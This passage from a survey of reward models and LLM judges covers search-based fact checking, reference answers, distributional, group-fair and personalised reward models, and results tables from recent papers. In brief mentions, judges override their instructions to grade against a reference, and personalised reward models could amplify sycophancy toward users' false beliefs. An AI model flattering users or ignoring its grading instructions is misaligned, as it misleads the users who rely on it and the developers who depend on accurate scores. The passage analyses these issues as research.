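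The remaining errors often followed from not opening pages. Models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they relied on search-result snippets, compared with 1.3% when they opened and cited a page. Part of this gap reflects differences between models, since Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate. A more controlled test used 50 claims about athletes' clubs. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. Errors fell from 11 to 1 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 to 8 for Qwen3-8B.

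So reading the right page isn't always enough. The researchers traced how strongly the models favoured the old and new clubs at each layer of the network. When Qwen3-8B failed, it favoured the new club in some of the upper layers, then switched to the old one just before answering. This may be a particular risk for a judge, because one of the candidate answers will often repeat the outdated fact, just as the prompt used by Walters and colleagues included the old club.

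Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They first check whether the search results contained the necessary information. They then ask the model again with only the correct sources, and once more with the other search results added back. If the model succeeds with only the correct sources but fails when the other results are added, they classify the failure as distraction. Distraction was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate models they tested. Search quality mattered too, since GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with an outside search tool than with its own.

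In both studies, the weak step came after retrieval. Walters and colleagues mostly saw models that hadn't read the page, while Hu, Singh and colleagues saw models that had the right information but followed a competing source. RewardAgent could have either problem. Its description includes no step for opening the pages it finds, so its judge may have seen only snippets.

### When the sources disagree

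One example from Hu, Singh and colleagues is the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards. An old page reports a tie between two people with four wins each, which was true until February 2024. A newer page names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. An unreliable page falsely credits someone else with six wins. Picking the newest page would give the wrong answer here. It would work on most existing benchmarks of changing facts, because nearly all the misleading pages in them are older than the correct one.

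A careful judge could resolve this case by checking the dates and reading the question closely. Other conflicts have no single right answer. In the example from Chua and colleagues, good sources support both 1957 and 1963 as the year of Malaysia's independence. Given one answer with each date, RewardAgent's fact checker would detect a contradiction, search for evidence and score each answer for accuracy. Its instructions don't cover cases where the sources support both. If the first page it found gave 1957, the answer with 1963 could lose a whole point.

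Findeis and colleagues avoided this problem by testing mainly on pairs where experts agree, and they note that a judge's goal is less clear on other pairs. A developer could have the checker score both answers equally when good sources support each, so that the preference score decides. That would at least keep an answer to a contested question from being treated as a factual error.

### The cost of checking during training

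A benchmark needs a few hundred verdicts, while reinforcement learning can need hundreds of thousands. Suppose a run has 10,000 prompts and the policy writes 16 answers to each. A scalar reward model processes 160,000 answers once each. The number of searches a judge would need depends on how it checks facts:

| Method | Searches |
|---|---|
| Check 20 claims per answer, with up to three searches each | Up to 9.6 million |
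| Compare every pair of answers, with one search per pair | 1.2 million |
| Search once per prompt and reuse the evidence for all 16 answers | 10,000 |

The limit of three searches per claim is the default in the fact checker that Findeis and colleagues used. The second row follows RewardAgent's method, which saves searches with two answers but loses much of that advantage with sixteen. Each search also adds a delay, and the language model has to write the query and read the results. Neither paper gives a price or time per score, but Findeis and colleagues report that the tool steps used most of the computing power in their experiments.

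Peng and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it takes too much computation. They used RewardAgent's Llama version to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then trained a small model on those pairs with DPO, so each answer needed scoring only once. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, was 54.8% before this training and 55.3% after it. Training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM instead lowered the score to 51.6%. The fact check therefore seems to have done more to prevent a loss of accuracy than to teach the model new facts. OpenReward's results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter policy, whose TriviaQA score stayed at about 50% while its scores on two other tests rose.

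### Reference answers

The other approach extends the idea of searching once per prompt. Someone works out a good answer before training, and the judge compares every new answer with it. Krumdick and colleagues found that a good human-written reference answer could matter more than a stronger judge.

References also help with writing, where there is usually no fact to look up. For *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected professional texts such as essays, stories and contracts, and wrote instructions that could have produced them. Their judge, GPT-5.2, scored new texts with the professional one beside it. The team then removed one part of the judge's prompt at a time and measured how often it agreed with expert annotators about which of two texts was better:

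| What the judge had | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Edit a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No list of traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference did the most harm on all four tasks, though the sample is small, with 50 instructions per task. Without the reference, the judge was barely above chance on writing from scratch. A finished text probably shows what good work looks like better than a list of criteria does. That would also fit Ye and Benton's finding that a judge learned more from graded stories than from rubrics written for each prompt.

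When people disagree about a criterion, though, a single reference answer reflects only one taste. If the reference for a wedding toast teases the groom, a judge may mark down a sweet toast for being different. A developer could supply one good example of each kind, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that.

A factual reference works only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The judge's instructions were to grade against the reference, so it should have accepted answers that matched the false reference and rejected those that contradicted it. A random swap could make the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* "Bing Russell", while a plausible swap used a mistake that a person might make. These are some of the results for questions from NQ-Open, a set of real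 search queries:

| Judge | Accepted matching answers, random swap | Accepted matching answers, plausible swap | Rejected contradicting answers, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that matched a random false reference. This went against its instructions, but a person given an answer key that names Bing Russell might also suspect a misprint. The plausible swaps are closer to real use, where the reference is right and what the judge learned in training is wrong or out of date. With those swaps, GPT-4o still rejected 29% of matching answers.

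Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge's own beliefs. When they swapped in an answer that the judge believed, the difference nearly vanished. Judges overrode references more often when the swapped-in name was famous, and less often on questions whose answers change quickly. A judge that doesn't know the pharmacy's hours has little reason to reject those in the reference. A former prime minister's name could cause more errors, because the judge may have seen it thousands of times.

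The paper presents this as a fundamental limitation that persists in larger models, but in its own results GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B mostly followed the reference. Changing the prompt helped less. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy under random swaps from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss under plausible swaps from 13 points to 8 but slightly increased it under random ones, because GPT-4o used the extra reasoning to argue that the reference was wrong.

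Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Hu, Singh and colleagues checked the answer keys for their questions about changing facts and found that 76% of the annotation errors came from answers that had changed since someone wrote the key. A judge that follows its reference as closely as GPT-5 does would usually mark a new prime minister's name wrong until someone updated the key.

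## Distributional and personalised reward models

A judge can use search to check when a pharmacy opens, but not to find out whether a groom's family would enjoy a toast that teases him. When people's preferences differ, a reward model can at least show this in its output by predicting a range of scores for each answer, keeping separate scores for different groups, or scoring answers for one particular user.

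### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, replaces each single score with a probability distribution. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is then

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

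where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, as with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an answer that half of people love and half hate. The spread is supposed to reflect hidden context, so it shouldn't disappear as the dataset grows.

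The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, the dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the model attributes to the prompt and answer, with the rest attributed to hidden context:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\text{mean of }\sigma^2}$$

With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The model had detected the conflict without anyone labelling it. The version with categories gave lower values for all three (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one method but has little meaning by itself.

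Detecting the conflict didn't make the models safer. On jailbreak prompts, they did better than an ordinary reward model only when the researchers ranked answers by the first percentile of the predicted distribution, a score that the model expects 99% of judgements to exceed:

| Model trained on the mixed labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
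| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A detailed answer to a dangerous request scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so the first percentile of its score distribution is low. Judging answers by that percentile is a cautious rule that suits jailbreaks, where harmlessness should take priority, but it would also penalise an answer that a few people merely find boring.

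### Finding the pairs that divide people

Disagreement between labels written to two different instructions is artificial. Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-and-variance method on the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and its accuracy fell close to chance. They then made two changes. First, because the original formula treats the scores of two answers as independent even though one person judges both, they made the scores more positively correlated when more annotators had called a tie. Second, they used the strength of each vote. A score difference below 0.5 represents a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant preference, and the model learns to match the share of annotators in each class. For HelpSteer2, they also built a model that predicts the share of annotators who will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5.

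They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a model correctly identifies the strongly divided pair when given one such pair and one agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Single-score models failed this test because they relied on the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. The mean-and-variance models weigh the gap against the two standard deviations.

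| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original mean and variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

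The best distributional model beats the best single-score model by about 0.16 AUROC on each dataset. On MultiPref, the best distributional model is the revised mean-and-variance model, which loses no accuracy. On HelpSteer2, it is the model that predicts ratings, which is 2.4 points less accurate than the best single-score model. The revised mean-and-variance model keeps its accuracy on HelpSteer2 but gains only about 0.09 AUROC. Even an AUROC of 0.65 is weak for a detector. If the divisiveness scores of agreed and divided pairs followed normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of agreed pairs would catch only about 23% of divided pairs. A developer could use the model to choose pairs for extra annotation, but removing the flagged pairs would leave most of the divided pairs in the data.

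### Why votes alone don't fix the spread

In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users prefer O, the answer that omits the grant. The mean-and-variance model fits this vote exactly when O's mean exceeds P's by 0.84 times their combined standard deviation. The vote doesn't determine the size of this gap, which could be 0.84 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 8.4 with a combined standard deviation of 10. It also doesn't determine how the variance is divided between the two answers. Ranking them by their 10th percentile puts P first if O has all the variance, and O first if P has it all. O has the higher mean in all of these fits, so the method still can't identify P as the answer that does more good on average.

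A model can narrow the possibilities by learning from similar prompts, but some ambiguity remains however many votes are collected. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves all predicted votes unchanged. This doesn't affect the choice between answers to one prompt, because their percentiles keep the same order. However, annotators compare answers only within a prompt, so the constant could also differ between prompts. We then can't tell from the votes whether people are more divided over wedding toasts than over bean recipes.

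Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels to each answer, which record whether its quality reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of reaching them, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the standard normal curve, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

Suppose people rate two wedding toasts on a scale with thresholds at 4 and 7:

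| Toast | Rated at least 4 | Rated at least 7 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 84% | 16% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Teasing | 69% | 31% | 5.5 | 3.0 |

A direct vote between these toasts would split evenly, and so would a vote between two equally bland ones. The anchor labels show that the teasing toast is the divisive one.

Existing preference datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues had either another reward model or an LLM judge score every answer, then divided the scores at two thresholds. This departs from the theory because one scorer's rating doesn't show what share of people would rate an answer at least 4. The learned spread may therefore partly measure how hard that scorer is to predict.

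The results suggest that the reward models also learned some of the stronger model's general judgement from the anchor labels. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench, but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE Preference, which uses people's choices. Trained on HelpSteer3, it gained 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 points on PPE Preference. The ordinary models in these comparisons had no anchor labels, so not all of the gains are evidence that predicting variance helps. Best-of-n provides more direct evidence, because ranking answers by a lower percentile raised the quality of the chosen answers, although that quality was measured by another reward model.

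### Separating preference from ignorance

A wide spread might mean that people disagree, or that the model doesn't know how they would judge the answer. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model designed to tell these apart. (It is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings.) The reward model adds several small scoring layers, called experts, to a frozen language model. Each expert outputs its own mean and variance for an answer.

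Training has two stages. In the first, an expert with high variance on a pair predicts close to 50% and learns little from that pair, so experts come to specialise in the kinds of choice they can predict. In the second, the experts stay fixed and a router learns to weight them according to the prompt. If a user requests a dark joke, the router might give more weight to an expert on humour than to one on safety. Differences between the experts' means are supposed to capture preferences, while each expert's variance captures ignorance.

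On RPR, a dataset in which the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion, PRISM averaged 83.2% and a single-score model 65.9%. However, the single-score model was not given the criterion, and MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that was, reached 82.2%. Most of PRISM's advantage over the single-score model therefore probably comes from using the criterion. PRISM's experts did specialise without labels, with some better at humour and storytelling and others at rigour and factual accuracy.

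Zhou and colleagues report that variance was about 25% higher on RewardBench, which was unfamiliar to the model, than on data like its training set. They take this as evidence that variance rises when the model lacks knowledge. But the model can also lack the answer to an ordinary-looking question, such as one about Sunday opening hours, and its variance may not reflect this. Checking whether variance rises when PRISM's verdicts are wrong would be more informative.

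Policies trained with PRISM's full distribution scored higher on Arena-Hard than those trained with a single-score model, with 20.2 versus 19.1 for Qwen3-4B and 6.6 versus 4.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But reinforcement learning still needs one number for each answer, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distribution to that number discards some of its information.

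### Smaller gaps for contested pairs

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the single score and try to make the gaps between scores reflect disagreement. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness, and treated the results as the votes of an imaginary population. If k of n votes favour the first answer, the margin is

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

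so a 10–0 vote gives 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

which demands a larger gap when the votes are unanimous. In one illustration, the answers to "What's the best season of the year?" are fall and summer. The ordinary model predicted that 85% of people would prefer one of them, and the model trained with margins predicted 62%. Both models remained 99% sure that the capital of France is Paris, not London.

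Three annotators then estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 test pairs. For the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It hardly changed for the other 44. A rise that small could be chance, and the comparison used estimated votes instead of real ones.

The method's main weakness is that ten samples from one language model may not disagree the way ten people would. If Llama always picks the longer answer, the margin will be 1 even on a pair that divides users evenly, and training will widen the gap between the two answers' scores. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic votes may misrepresent groups of users, and recommend them only where collecting new human votes would cost too much.

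### Protecting the worst-served group

None of these methods says whose preference should prevail. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r_u is a reward model for group u. An expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the groups by alternating between estimating each annotator's group and retraining each group's reward model. *MPO* (2025) relates this rule to the more common weighted sum of rewards. Taking the minimum is equivalent to using the weights that give the policy the lowest sum.

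Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a single reward model must differ from a group's own reward model. The bound grows with the distinctiveness of the group's preferences and shrinks with its share of the population. If one group makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%, the bound is nine times as large for the minority. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward produced very positive reviews without regard to length. The researchers created these groups, so the experiment doesn't show how cleanly real annotators divide into groups.

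The rule can have a surprising result in the Pell Grant example. If the policy mentions the grant with probability p, and we ignore the penalty for drift, low-income students get a mean benefit of 10p and everyone else gets 1 − p. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/11, so the students who need the grant would hear about it only 9% of the time. They gain so much from each mention that the richer majority becomes the worse-served group at any higher probability.

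A real system couldn't learn these benefits from comparisons. If the developer rescaled each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, the policy would mention the grant half the time. The zero point matters too. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but could make the group look well served whatever the policy does. The minimum compares scores across groups, so someone has to decide how to put them on a common scale.

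The algorithm finds the groups, but the developer still chooses how many to look for and whom to recruit. Two clusters might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, with low-income students spread across both. Because the rule ignores a group's size, any small cluster can pull the policy towards its members' preferences, even if they enjoy insults. Chakraborty and colleagues protect each group's average, which can also hide a badly served person within the group.

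### Scoring for one user

Group objectives still look for one policy to suit everyone. Consider the two toasts with a mean rating of 5.5, and assume that people's ratings of one are unrelated to their ratings of the other:

| System | Choice | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest mean | Either toast | 5.5 |
| Picks the highest 10th percentile | Sweet, by 3.6 to 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Knows each user's taste | Teasing for half of users, sweet for the rest | 6.8 |

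The cautious system avoids some very bad results but doesn't raise the average. Personalisation raises it by 1.3 points, provided the system has accurate information about what each user likes.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models do. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, with a list of what that user needed from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the list and another to avoid it. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the second kind about 1.5. The best model was also Gemini 3 Flash:

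| What Gemini 3 Flash had | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| The user's profile and true criteria as well | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The figures in the first row measure the model's accuracy without any information about the user, so they don't show how well it makes personalised judgements. The model did well only where the user's needs matched what most people would want. Ma and colleagues also make this point. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful by general standards, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 or more for the preferred answers. A simple classifier given only style features reached up to 65% accuracy, so models could rely on stylistic shortcuts more than the paper suggests.

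Giving reward models the user's past posts generally made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria. Customisable reward models also did well once someone had stated the criteria, so inferring the criteria seems harder than applying them.

Reward models with higher accuracy on this benchmark also don't always choose better answers. Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, and found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between benchmark accuracy and how well the chosen answers met users' criteria. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy of the six but came second at choosing answers. With only six models, the true correlation could be negative.

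### Whether a stated profile changes the verdict

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the judges explicit profiles. They combined 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey with 16 sets of style preferences, such as concise over wordy or warm over formal. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both. A judge should change its choice when the profile changes.

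Adding a full profile raised the best of six models' accuracy from 42% to about 75%. The full profile contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly with the relevant information. Even so, the judges often missed a preference in a long profile that they could apply when it was given alone. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at finding the relevant statements.

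Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values. According to one user's profile, God was not important in their life, but they valued traditional norms for children. Without reasoning, the model picked an answer that affirmed faith. With reasoning, it took the statement about God into account and picked the answer that acknowledged secular alternatives.

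When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points. The instructions didn't say which should matter more, so this isn't strictly an error, but few people would accept an answer that opposes their moral views just because it is brief. The bias persisted when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. Ghate and colleagues also found that, without a profile, the models leaned towards secular values. Users may therefore get the model's defaults on anything their profile leaves out.

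### Objections to personal reward models

Most users will never label enough answers to train a personal reward model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could train per-user models on only one of its dataset families, because in the others each prompt came from a different person, who had a history but no preference labels. If someone picks their usual side 80% of the time, the majority of five comparisons that isolate one taste will match that side 94% of the time. Ten separate tastes would take fifty such comparisons. Developers can reduce the number needed by using data from similar users or inferring criteria from past posts, though both risk stereotyping. For the toast, asking whether the groom minds jokes about his old girlfriends would be easier.

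**Privacy.** A profile that helps with contested questions is likely to include the user's religion, politics and family circumstances. Ghate and colleagues say real systems should get explicit permission and let users inspect or delete what is stored. Developers also have a practical reason to collect less, since judges in their study did much better with a few relevant statements than with two hundred. A short list of criteria that the user can edit would be safer than a full history, though an entry such as "prefers secular answers" would still be sensitive.

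If a user's profile includes a false belief, a personalised reward model may score agreeing with it above correcting it, and training can then amplify sycophancy. The boundary between values and facts is not always clear. For example, Ghate and colleagues quote a survey statement that immigrants increase crime rates, which people can check against evidence. A reward model that treats this claim as a value will favour whichever answer confirms the user's view. One safeguard is to check factual claims without access to the profile and let the profile affect only things like tone, length and emphasis. This works for simple facts such as opening hours, but many political answers mix facts and values in a single sentence. Ghate and colleagues also warn that personalisation techniques could push users towards an ideology.

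**Harm to other people.** A reward model personalised to one user can favour responses that hurt someone else. For example, the user may love a toast that names the groom's former girlfriend and describes how they broke up, but she may be mortified. The user's profile contains nothing about her, so better personalisation would only make the system more certain that the user likes the toast. A developer can set limits that apply to everyone and personalise within them, but people disagree about where those limits belong. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that personal or community-specific models might avoid the need to combine conflicting preferences. That seems right for the length of a recipe, but not when the response one person prefers affects someone else.

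### From a measured disagreement to an answer

When a model predicts that an answer will divide people, the system has to work out why. Annotators who don't know the pharmacy's hours may split over two conflicting answers just as they split over the toasts. In the pharmacy case, the system should look up the hours, not search for an answer that offends nobody. A distribution fitted to votes can't distinguish the two cases by itself, because ignorance and taste can produce the same votes.

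If the difference is one of taste, a developer has to decide how much caution is appropriate. Suppose the teasing toast's mean rises to 7 while everything else stays the same. The sweet toast still scores higher at the 10th percentile, by 3.6 to 3.2, but the teasing one scores higher at the 20th, by 4.5 to 4.2. The developer can't learn which percentile to use from a preference dataset, because the choice depends on how bad it would be to upset a family at a wedding compared with giving them a dull speech.

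The system could instead offer both toasts or ask which kind the user wants. Offering both is quick for a toast but can make a long report tedious. Asking takes the user a moment and can settle the matter. Current judges favour offering both, though. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge score replies to vague prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A policy trained on those scores would learn to stop asking, even if its reward model correctly detected that people disagree.
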